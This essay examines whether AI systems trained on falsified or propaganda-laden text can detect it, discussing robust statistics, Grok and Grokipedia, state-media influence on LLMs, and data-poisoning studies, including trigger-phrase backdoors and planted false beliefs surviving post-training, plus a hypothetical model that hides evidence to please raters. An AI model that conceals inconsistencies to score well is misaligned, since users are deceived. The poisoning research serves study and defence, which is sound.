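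Suppose an epidemic killed 50,000 people in a country of 2,500 villages, an average of 20 per village, but the official toll is 5,000, or two per village. A researcher obtains the death registers of 1,000 villages. Only 200 are genuine, and the government has rewritten the other 800 to average two deaths each. Averaging all the registers gives 5.6 deaths per village, or 14,000 for the country, which is far too low. Going by the majority of registers gives the official toll, which is even less accurate.

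If half or less of the data is genuine, no method can be sure of finding the right answer from the data alone, because the forged data could look exactly like the genuine data, only shifted to a different average. Charikar and his co-authors therefore ask for a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Forged registers that resemble the genuine ones can't move the estimate far, and those that differ a lot form a separate group that an algorithm can find. The genuine registers are a fifth of the data, so there is room for only about five separate groups of that size, however the government arranges its forgeries. In general, if the genuine share is α, the list has roughly 1/α entries.

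The researcher can then visit a few villages chosen at random and count the new graves. Counts of around 20 would rule out the candidate answer of two deaths per village. The number of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate answers, so a handful can be enough. This helps most when the unknown has many parts, such as deaths by age, month and cause, because a few visits might be enough to pick the right one of five complete tables, though they could never fill in such a table from scratch.

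The guarantee has conditions:

- At least a share α of the data must be genuine.
- The genuine records must be independent draws from a single distribution with limited spread.
- There must be enough data, and for the general form of the result the measure of error must be convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points).
- The trusted records must come from the same distribution as the genuine ones, so visiting only villages near the capital would not do.

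Even then, the best answer on the list may be rough. When the task is to estimate an average, the proven limit on that answer's error is proportional to σ√(log(2/α)/α), where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. The limit is about three times as large when a fifth of the data is genuine as when four fifths are. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, and that a learner using a trusted sample to choose from such a list is left with the list's error.

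News about an epidemic fits these conditions poorly. Honest newspapers copy each other too, so even the genuine articles are not independent. If the censors have removed every true account, α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. A language model also doesn't run this algorithm when it learns to predict text, and by default it may reproduce the majority account. The theorem still shows that a mostly false dataset can be very useful to someone who has a little reliable information from elsewhere.

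### What good aims add

A model can recognise copies or pick from a list whether or not its aims are good. A propagandist could use the same techniques to find out which forgeries were too obvious. Good aims affect whether a model uses these techniques and what it tells the user.

Suppose one model is trained only to please raters who know only the official toll, while an equally capable model tries to give its users the true one. The first model has no reason to look at pension tables, and if it came across the discrepancy, mentioning it might lower its score. The second has a reason to doubt the official toll, check it and disclose what it finds. It might say that the twelve articles seem to repeat one ministry statement, and that 5,000 deaths can't account for the whole fall in pension payments. Disclosing this is useful even if the model can't work out the true toll, because the user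 may be able to phone a relative in the country or find someone who kept a parish register.

A model disposed to doubt its data may mistake honest errors for deception. If 1 per cent of honest records clash with others by accident, a model that checks 1,000 of them will find about ten clashes where nobody has lied. If it treated each clash as proof of deception, it would be making the same mistake as a conspiracy theorist. An aligned model needs an estimate of how many clashes to expect in honest records before it can judge that there are too many, and alignment alone doesn't provide that estimate.

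### Grok and the corpus of human knowledge

In June 2025 Musk proposed having a model correct its own corpus. Hadas Gold's CNN article, *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, traces the proposal to a Grok answer stating that more political violence had come from the right than from the left since 2016. The answer, given to a user, cited government sources including the Department of Homeland Security. Musk called it "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He announced his plan on 20 June (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). His post said the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the result because there was "far too much garbage" in uncorrected data (Axios, 2025, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*).

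Critics objected mainly to who would decide what counted as an error. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the plan "Straight out of 1984". Digital Watch's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to replace historical facts* quotes the logic professor Bernardino Sassoli de' Bianchi, who called it "narrative control, not innovation". Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had fired from Twitter, told Axios that other companies were already having such conversations and that Musk was just "dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud".

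Musk is right that raw web text contains a lot of garbage, but the plan has a problem even if everyone involved means well. To delete errors, a model needs a standard for what an error is. If its only standard is what it learned from the corpus, it will tend to delete whatever disagrees with most of the corpus. In the epidemic example, a model that had accepted the low toll would remove the three articles that contradict it, and with them the conflict that a capable system needs in order to detect a falsehood. The next model would have twelve articles that agree and none that disagree. If it treated them as independent, its odds for the low toll would rise from about 2,050 to 1 to about 26,000 to 1. Even if it treated them as copies of one ordinary source, the probability it gave the low toll would rise from 16 to 70 per cent.

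Logic and arithmetic are partial exceptions, because a model can use them to find a contradiction whatever the corpus says. But they can show only that the pension table and the official toll are inconsistent. To decide which to correct, the model needs outside evidence, like what the researcher gathered by visiting the villages.

Musk did bring in standards from outside the corpus. He asked X users to send in "divisive facts", which he called politically incorrect but true. According to Axios, the suggestions included Holocaust denial. The following month, AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, published by eNCA, reported that Grok 4 began researching whether to colonise Mars by looking up Musk's latest posts on the subject. Sources like these can serve as a trusted sample only if they are more reliable than the data they are meant to correct.

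xAI tried out the rewriting half of the plan with Grokipedia, which it launched in October 2025. Musk had said that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page and determine "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", as Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, reported. Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of its roughly 885,000 articles and found that 56 per cent carried a notice saying that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Those articles closely resembled the originals. The rest departed further, and 11.7 per cent of them cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors blacklist, against 0.9 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles.

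Musk could fairly reply that this measures Grokipedia by the standards of editors he distrusts, and Triedman does part-time contract work for a branch of Wikimedia. But the two researchers also used reliability scores that combine several outside ratings, and Grokipedia again did worse. Websites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 per cent of Grokipedia's. These scores rate websites, so they don't establish how many sentences in either encyclopedia are true. The only evidence on that question is smaller in scale. For example, PolitiFact's Loreben Tuquero (2025) found that Grokipedia's entries were error-prone where they differed from Wikipedia's. Outsiders also can't examine the standard that Grok applied. Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, noted that xAI had not published how the encyclopedia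 works or how it reviews suggested corrections.

### When the forger fakes independence too

A forger who knows how readers detect copies can disguise them. He can vary the style and publication date of the twelve articles, give tolls from 4,700 to 5,300, and put a different small mistake in each. He can also plant a mild critic who puts the toll at 7,000, so that the sources aren't suspiciously unanimous. A reader who looks for signs of copying will find none and will return to odds of about 2,050 to 1.

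The usual reply is that this gets harder as the lie touches more facts. Suppose each record the forger changes has an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a slip that a careful reader would catch. The chance of at least one slip is about 18 per cent if he changes ten records and about 87 per cent if he changes a hundred. Some records will also be out of his reach because they belong to foreign insurers or airlines. In terms of the two-worlds proof, each one that survives makes the two corpora easier to tell apart.

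A forger can tell fewer lies by lying about something more general. According to a LessWrong summary of *Dark Side Epistemology*, a liar who wants to convince an expert must falsify many specific facts, or else general laws or the rules of thought. The government might claim that 45,000 pensioners emigrated that year, which would explain both the pension savings and the empty flats. But then the neighbouring countries should have recorded 45,000 elderly arrivals, and the government doesn't keep their records. A developer who falsifies his own training data faces a different problem. Marcus predicted that a model trained on deliberately altered data might do worse on other tests, which Musk might not be willing to accept.

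The reply is weaker where one office controls many records. If the pension tables, the census and the hospital statistics all come from a single government database, the forger can change them together, and the slips are no longer independent. Language models have also made it much easier to write twelve different articles. And some lies are connected to very few other facts. A death toll of 50,000 leaves traces in pensions, housing and insurance, but what the health minister told his colleagues in a private meeting in the first week may be recorded only in the official minutes. A model that could correct the toll might still be unable to tell that someone had rewritten those minutes.

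## The case that data quality and values cannot be separated

A language model learns what matters to people from the same text that teaches it what happened, so anyone who falsifies enough of that text might also change what the model values. A model that learned about a cabinet meeting from rewritten minutes, for example, would be wrong about the meeting. People who disagree about whether it could notice the error mostly agree that its intentions would still be good. If falsified text can change those intentions too, a system trained on a distorted corpus may be unable to stay aligned for long.

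The arguments that data quality and values cannot be separated come from different people and don't all support the same conclusion. Some words both describe and judge, so a forger who changes how they are used changes the description and the judgment together. A model may take on the character of whoever seems to have written its corpus. Good values lead to harm when a system applies them to false information. People also need values of their own to decide which sources are distorted.

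### Raising a model

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want developers to join knowledge and values deliberately. Developers usually build a capable model first and adjust its values afterwards, which they call "putting lipstick on a pig". By then, they argue, pretraining has given the model "whichever values happen to be implicit in the raw pre-training data". Because that text has many authors, the model becomes a "mixture of personas", and the right prompt can bring out any of them.

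"From Model Training to Model Raising" proposes rewriting the training corpus as the experience of a single "I". Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would get "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" followed by the opening lines. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship, and see simple definitions of honesty before hard cases in journalism and medicine. The paper predicts that including values from the first training token (a word or part of one) will make knowledge, skills and values "intrinsically much harder to separate".

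That is a hope for future models, and their complaint about present ones suggests the opposite. They say that people can easily jailbreak even the best models, meaning that a cunning prompt can make a model ignore its values. Jailbreaks are worrying because the model keeps its knowledge and skills. In today's models, then, values seem quite easy to separate from knowledge and skills.

The plan also wouldn't keep falsehoods out. Aydin and colleagues suggest that an existing model could rewrite the corpus and so pass on all its knowledge and values to the new model. If the existing model had wrongly learned that the epidemic killed 5,000 people, the kind grandfather in the rewritten corpus would give that number, and the new model would learn it.

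Three of the five authors later tested a version of the idea with a larger team. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. They had a language model add short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents, judging the preceding text against a written set of values. A model trained on both learned about the world from the documents and what an assistant should care about from the comments. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage and some never. All of them then had the same post-training.

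The team gave the models moral dilemmas unlike anything the training had targeted. In one, an AI system finds that someone fabricated the results of a life-saving drug trial, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. Models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. General capabilities stayed much the same. Models given the comments early avoided risky choices more often than those given them late, by about 4 percentage points at a smaller model size and 19 at a larger one. Even the larger model had only 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), tiny by current standards.

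This supports Aydin and colleagues on timing. It also shows that developers can change a model's values without changing its facts, since the documents were the same and the comments added only about half a per cent to the text. If those documents had contained the false death toll, the model that ranked truthfulness highest would presumably have learned it like the rest. The benefit also shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character in the comments, so even values present from the start of training depended on later training. For a distorted corpus, a more informative experiment would be to falsify the documents and keep the comments.

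### Words that describe and judge at once

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) argues that facts and values are entangled in ordinary words such as "cruel". A historian who writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel is describing him. A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel is also criticizing the teacher, and would puzzle listeners by adding that he is a good man. Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "wrong", which judge without describing much.

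Putnam argues that "cruel" cannot be split into a description, "causes deep suffering", and a separate expression of disapproval, a suggestion he finds in the work of R. M. Hare, because the description picks out the wrong acts. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused great pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam thinks we can sort such cases only if we can take up, at least in imagination, the point of view of people who use the word to judge.

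Suppose a government forces farmers to sell their land, with soldiers at the door, and every newspaper reports that the farmers consented. A model that learns the word "consent" from many such reports will be wrong about the farmers, and it may also have learned that a signature given under threat counts as consent. If its developer then trains it to respect people's consent, it will apply that principle and still treat the next forced sale as acceptable. The same could happen with "terrorist" if the press uses it for peaceful protesters, or with "famine" if the press uses it only for hunger in enemy countries and calls hunger at home a poor harvest. This makes a model's values harder to fix in post-training, because developers write their principles in words that the model learned from the corpus.

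But lying about whether people consented is easier than changing what "consent" means. A broad corpus also contains law books, novels and quarrels between spouses that use the word in its ordinary sense. A model that learned the word from these sources might also learn the falsehood that no soldiers came to the farmers' doors, but then only its facts would be wrong. And many important falsehoods don't involve a thick word. The false claim "The epidemic killed 5,000 people" doesn't change the meaning of "killed".

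Philosophers also dispute whether thick words fuse description and judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out an argument from John McDowell, on which Putnam also draws. If the description could be separated from the judgement, an outsider who didn't understand the judgement could still learn which things the word applies to. McDowell thinks no outsider could do this, so he concludes that the two cannot be separated. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka reply that description and judgement can be separate parts of a word's meaning even if an outsider couldn't learn to apply the word. On their analysis, to call a distribution "just" is to say roughly that it is good, and that certain unspecified features of how it shares things out make it good. The judgement is a distinct part of that meaning, but nobody can tell which distributions are just without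 making it. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the distinction between facts and values but still doubts that thick concepts refute it.

If a forger changes which sales count as consensual, a model trained to respect consent will protect different people. This harms the farmers whichever side is right about whether the word "consent" has one part or two.

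### Taking on the author's character

A model predicts text better if it can work out who wrote it, since a tabloid and a medical journal would continue the same sentence differently. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that sources which tend to be truthful resemble each other in what they believe and how they write, as the BBC and the *New York Times* do, so a model can group them under one "persona". The model can then infer from the start of a passage whether its author fits that persona, and continue the passage accordingly.

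*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to chatbots, arguing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If propagandists wrote much of the corpus, more of those characters might deceive the public for the good of the state. Training the model to be helpful could then produce an Assistant that is helpful but still spreads propaganda.

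Whether false data damages a model's values depends on what kind of author the model infers. A clerk who honestly copied a false death toll from a ministry bulletin and an official who invented it may write identical articles. If the model attributes them to the clerk, it learns a wrong number from an honest person, and there is no particular reason to expect its values to suffer. It can infer the official only if something in the text reveals the deception, such as a conflict with the pension tables. A perfect forgery should therefore do less damage to a model's values than a clumsy one, although it does more damage to its beliefs. The clues that reveal a deception could teach a model to lie, but a capable, well-meaning model would also use them to find the truth.

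A model can also infer that a speaker is lying without becoming a liar itself. It has to represent the official to predict what he will say next, just as a novelist has to imagine a villain. Whether the Assistant picks up his habits depends on post-training, and researchers don't know how fully the persona account explains post-training's effects. In its *persona selection model* summary, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave. The summary leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no persona, and whether the account will hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training. Experiments on emergent misalignment, where a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, test the idea more directly.

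### Good values applied to false facts

A health minister in a neighbouring country of the same size has $100 million and asks an aligned model how to save the most lives. The same epidemic will arrive next winter. Vaccination would use the whole budget and halve the deaths. A clean-water programme would instead save one life for every $10,000, or 10,000 lives in all.

A model that has learned the false toll of 5,000 calculates that vaccination would save 2,500 people, so it recommends clean water, which would save 10,000. With the true toll of 50,000, vaccination would save 25,000. Following the model's advice would therefore save 15,000 fewer people, even though the model's goal is to save as many as possible. A model designed to favor a vaccine manufacturer would have given the minister better advice, because it would have recommended vaccination. Giving more weight to human life wouldn't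 correct the first model's error, because it would still calculate from the false toll.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives an example of how beliefs and wishes combine. The belief that an antibiotic cures an infection may move someone to take it if she believes she has that infection and either wants to get well or thinks she ought to treat it. If someone deceives her about the drug or the infection, the same sensible wish can lead her to take a useless pill or refuse a useful one.

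An aligned system needs true beliefs before people can safely act on its advice. That is a good reason for developers to care about data, but it doesn't show that data quality and values are inseparable. The example of the minister's adviser works only because a system can have good values and a false belief. If alignment were defined by results, data quality and values would be inseparable only because of that definition.

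### Who decides which sources are distorted

Developers who want to protect a model from falsified text have to decide which text is falsified. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, had to do this for TildeOpen, its 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages, including Russian. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters.

One filter removed whole websites, in every language. Its blacklists included Russian state-controlled outlets sanctioned by the European Union and sites restricted by Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council. The EU began banning such outlets in March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban. The developers call compliance "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice".

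The other filter applied only to Russian text. The developers still found strongly anti-Western material and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained, so they used a statistical method to group the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, which held about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. They made this decision on their own authority and don't claim that any law required it.

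They defend the choice by citing Russian law. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the campaign in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 widened Russia's restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Russian web text on these subjects is therefore likely to show a single view, which arises "not from organic societal consensus but from legal suppression of the alternatives". They say writers in the corpus's other languages can and do express a range of views on the same subjects.

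Most of this argument is about evidence, and someone with no opinion on the war could accept it. If a government jails people for disagreeing, agreement among its newspapers is weak evidence of what happened. But the developers also object that unfiltered text would teach the model anti-LGBT hate speech and justifications for military aggression. That objection is a judgement about which content is bad, and it would apply even if the content were all accurate.

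The choice of method also involved a judgement. A topic filter selects documents by subject, so it could delete a Russian mother's doubts about the war along with the state's account of it. In the epidemic case, it would remove both the official toll and any nurse's post that had escaped the censors, leaving the model with no information about the epidemic instead of false information. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. Somebody has to decide how much of that loss to accept to keep propaganda out, and no fact about the documents settles it. The developers report no evaluation of the model's political bias, so their results don't establish whether the filter helped.

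Calling a source distorted can depend on facts as well as on the curator's politics. A developer in Moscow could use the same software to delete Western reporting on the war, but to justify this as Tilde does, he would have to show that Western governments imprison people for disagreeing with them about it.

Putnam would add that even factual questions involve values. People choose between accounts of the world by how coherent, simple and plausible they are, and they can't check that these standards lead to the truth without relying on the standards themselves. The same is true when they decide which records and testimony to trust. He doesn't think this justifies scepticism, and he distinguishes these epistemic values from ethical ones. For example, two curators who disagree bitterly about Ukraine can still agree that an editor facing 15 years in prison is an unreliable witness.

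### The replies from Hume and Bostrom

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason for thinking that a mind's goals and abilities can vary independently. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent system could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

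The thesis doesn't quite answer the worry about a distorted corpus, because a brilliant planner can have false beliefs. David Hume's view that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire is a closer reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral motivation reports a common argument for this view, which is that two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet only one of them writes a cheque. Defenders of Hume add that a belief is supposed to fit the world, so contrary facts count against it, whereas a desire can persist whatever the facts are. On this view, changing a figure in a model's beliefs from 50,000 to 5,000 would not change its wish to tell the user the truth.

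Some philosophers, including McDowell, hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself. If they are right, a forger who persuaded a model that forced sales are fair might remove its motive for opposing them. But a belief about a death toll is not a moral belief, and no one in this dispute has to think that the number alone makes anyone more or less honest. Bostrom also argues that orthogonality could hold even if Hume was wrong, for example if an agent had other desires strong enough to override the motivation from its moral beliefs.

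Hume and Bostrom discuss what is possible, so their replies count only against arguments that data quality and values are conceptually inseparable. Putnam's argument about thick words is one of these, because he denies that anyone can fully state the facts about cruelty or consent without drawing on values. The argument about curation is also partly conceptual, because calling a corpus "distorted" both describes and judges it. But that judgement is the curator's, and it doesn't settle what the model will value.

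The argument that a model takes on its authors' character concerns only causal separability. A model that learns from propagandists without becoming one is easy to imagine, but developers may not be able to build it by training on propagandists' text. Bostrom's thesis doesn't settle whether they can, since he says in a footnote that it doesn't imply it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal. The health minister's case raises a different practical problem, because the minister will still get bad advice even if a developer can improve the model's values without changing its data.

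Bostrom also allows some weak limits on which minds can have which goals. A very unintelligent system, for example, might not have the memory for complex motives. Similarly, a model cannot aim to protect consent if its corpus left it with no usable concept of consent. To report a death toll, however, it only needs to understand death, counting and the difference between a true report and a false one, and a government hiding one epidemic has no reason to tamper with those concepts.

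## Whether alignment training removes false beliefs already learned

Developers post-train a model before releasing it, which changes a great deal about how it answers. If post-training also removed false beliefs learned in pretraining, such as a false death toll, a distorted corpus would matter much less. The experiments so far suggest that ordinary post-training leaves at least part of a distortion in place, but they provide little evidence of how much it removes.

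### State media in the training data

A state that controls its press is the closest real counterpart to the government in the epidemic case. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), looked for the effects of such control in six studies, five of them about China. To get text that the state had demonstrably written or selected, they used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and another 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

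They first searched CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web pages, for documents that share long runs of words with those articles. Of roughly 190 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64 per cent) matched, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that name political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword, while pages about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Research assistants checked a sample by hand and judged that at least 85.6 per cent of the pairs just above the cut-off involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

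Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The text has spread to other parts of the web, so a blacklist of official Chinese sites, like the one Tilde used for Russian outlets, would miss most of it.

An open dataset doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on. So the team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and counted how often the models produced a near copy of the rest. The rates ranged from 3 to almost 10 per cent, at least as high as for common phrases from the general Chinese web. A model that can finish such a phrase has probably seen it in training. But it might have learned to treat the phrase as propaganda, so this test can't show whether the text changed the models' answers.

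### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

To test this, Waight and colleagues experimented on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, which they chose partly because its training data contained very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics from the same years, or general web text with the state articles removed. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions.

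GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning. When asked in Chinese, the model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one retrained on 64,000 general web documents answered that it is, while the one retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

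All three sets made the answers more favourable, so some of the shift comes simply from training on more Chinese text. But the scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news on similar subjects. This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the cause, and the slant remained after post-training.

The post-training was light, however. The models learned to follow instructions in English, without the preference training that a commercial chatbot gets. They were also trained on the state articles just before the fine-tuning, and later training text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training. They also measured favourability rather than falsehood. A flattering answer about a leader can be accurate, so the result is better evidence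 that slant survives than that any particular false belief does.

### The same question in two languages

Only the company that trains a commercial model can alter its training data, but anyone can ask the model the same question in two languages. A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question, so if Chinese state media have influenced it, it should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

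The team put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants compared them in pairs. The assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, no different from guessing.

With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the Chinese answer won 68.8 per cent of comparisons about China for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. All four models had been through extensive commercial post-training. The more capable model in each family had the larger gap, which counts against the idea that capability alone overcomes the effects of propaganda, though two pairs of models are weak evidence. The pattern was the same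 for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy would dominate the text in that language. They asked about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

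The comparisons between languages and countries are correlational. People who write in Chinese may praise their government more than people who write in English for reasons unrelated to scripts from Beijing. The researchers can more easily exclude the possibility that some languages produce more favorable answers about every country, because the link with press freedom disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the languages of the 37 countries. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data explains all six better than anything else does. That seems right to me for China, where they have the copied text and the Llama experiment as well as the correlation, but the case for the other countries depends much more on analogy.

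None of the audits compares a commercial model before and after post-training, so they can't show how much slant post-training removed. Post-training may even have widened the gap between languages. If a company's raters work mostly in English, they will correct the English answers more than the Chinese ones.

The audited models date from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since repeated the tests. *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Unlike the original study, the replication leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the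 questions in the Chinese and English test, so its result covers only the questions it answered in both languages.

### Planted falsehoods

An older experiment used plainly false claims. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and used 0.1 per cent of those tokens to plant chosen beliefs. Some planted claims favoured one product over another. Others were false factual comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas.

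The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, before training them on human preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The poisoned models still had a consistent bias towards the planted answers compared with models trained on clean data. After both stages, the largest model answered that Texas covers 121,500 square miles and California 126,500. Texas is in fact more than 50% larger than California.

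"Persistent" here means that the researchers could still measure a difference after post-training. They didn't measure the planted beliefs numerically beforehand, so post-training may have weakened them. The team also planted a lot of text. A tenth of a per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or roughly a million tokens for each of about a hundred claims if they shared the space equally. A million tokens is the length of some 1,500 newspaper articles. That is a lot of coverage for a false claim about Texas, but a national press could easily write that much about an epidemic in one winter.

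But commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so the same articles would be a much smaller share of their corpus. The articles could still teach these models a false belief if that takes a certain number of documents rather than a certain share of the corpus.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., October 2025) reported that about 250 poisoned documents made models produce gibberish when a particular trigger phrase appeared. The effect was much the same in models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The models had not come to believe anything false, so the finding does not show whether alignment training removes false beliefs, though people sometimes cite it as the answer.

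The difference matters because nothing else in the corpus indicates what should follow a rare trigger phrase, so adding more ordinary text does little to dilute the lesson. But every document that gives or implies the true death toll contradicts a false one, and a larger corpus may contain more of those documents. The experiment doesn't show that 250 false articles would change what a large model believes about an epidemic. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a gibberish attack could survive post-training when it made up 0.001 per cent of the corpus, but they tested beliefs only at 0.1 per cent.

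Medical research provides some evidence about smaller amounts of false training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in its answers rose by 4.8 per cent. The increase was small, but the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have had no warning. These benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions across the whole of medicine, and few of the questions cover the poisoned subjects. A model that picks the right option in an exam may also still write something dangerous when a patient asks an open question.

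The team tried to repair poisoned models with better prompts, further fine-tuning and documents to consult, but none of these solved the problem. Checking the finished answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases, worked much better and caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. This left the model's beliefs unchanged and relied on facts that other people had verified. Medicine has databases of that kind, but there probably isn't one for an epidemic that was censored.

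### Why human ratings leave a false number alone

Preference training works on the difference between two answers. Suppose a model gives two replies to the question about the epidemic. One is "The epidemic killed 5,000 people. I'm sorry if you lost someone." The other is "The epidemic killed 5,000 people. Anything else?" A rater prefers the first. DPO then adjusts the model to increase

log [P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] − log [P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)],

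where P is the probability that the model now gives to a reply and P₀ is the probability that it gave before this training started.

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Both replies open with the same sentence, so it contributes the same factor to both fractions and cancels, leaving only the words after it. The rating therefore pushes the model towards sympathy but does not directly affect the number. It might still shift a little, because the model uses the same weights for everything, but there is no reason for it to shift towards 50,000.

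Ratings can correct the toll a model gives for the epidemic only if one of the rated replies contains the true figure. If the model outputs that figure, 50,000, once in a thousand attempts, about one pair of replies in 500 will include it. Raters who know only the official figure will mark that reply down, which makes the true answer rarer still. Developers are also unlikely to ask about a foreign epidemic from some years ago, since they choose questions to make a model useful and safe in general. Fine-tuning on example answers has a similar limit, because the examples can include only information available to the people or models that write them.

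So the obstacle is mostly a lack of information. Further training can change a model's beliefs when the text is about the right subject. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 simple facts, such as what hockey players call the rubber object they hit. They varied the share of passages that gave a plausible wrong answer.

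When a tenth of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. When half were false, the rate was 27 to 33 per cent, and when nine tenths or more were false, it was above 55 per cent, with a peak of about 64. (The paper's abstract gives 55 per cent for the whole range from one half upwards, which its detailed results don't support.) A model would keep its original answer through a long stretch of training and then switch abruptly. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly constant as the amount of false text increased, so a developer couldn't rely on them as a warning.

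Scores on two alignment benchmarks also showed no significant change in six of eight comparisons. One of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests for common misconceptions, so a model could learn false facts about hockey without its score changing. The experiment was artificial in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The training text contained only these few facts, and models trained on it for longer began to repeat themselves when asked to justify their false answers. The models received no alignment training afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new beliefs would have survived it.

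If repetition can replace a true answer with a false one, it can presumably do the reverse. A developer could write many passages that give the real death toll and train the model on them, but only if the developer already knew the toll. For a falsehood that no one at the company has noticed, post-training can at most teach a general habit, such as distrusting official figures from governments that control the press. Developers could teach that habit without knowing about this epidemic, and it might lead the model to qualify its answer even though it had learned the wrong number.

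### Distortion that post-training adds

The same ratings could train the true toll out of a model that had learned it from a sound corpus. Developers can also introduce a slant on purpose, or because a government requires it.

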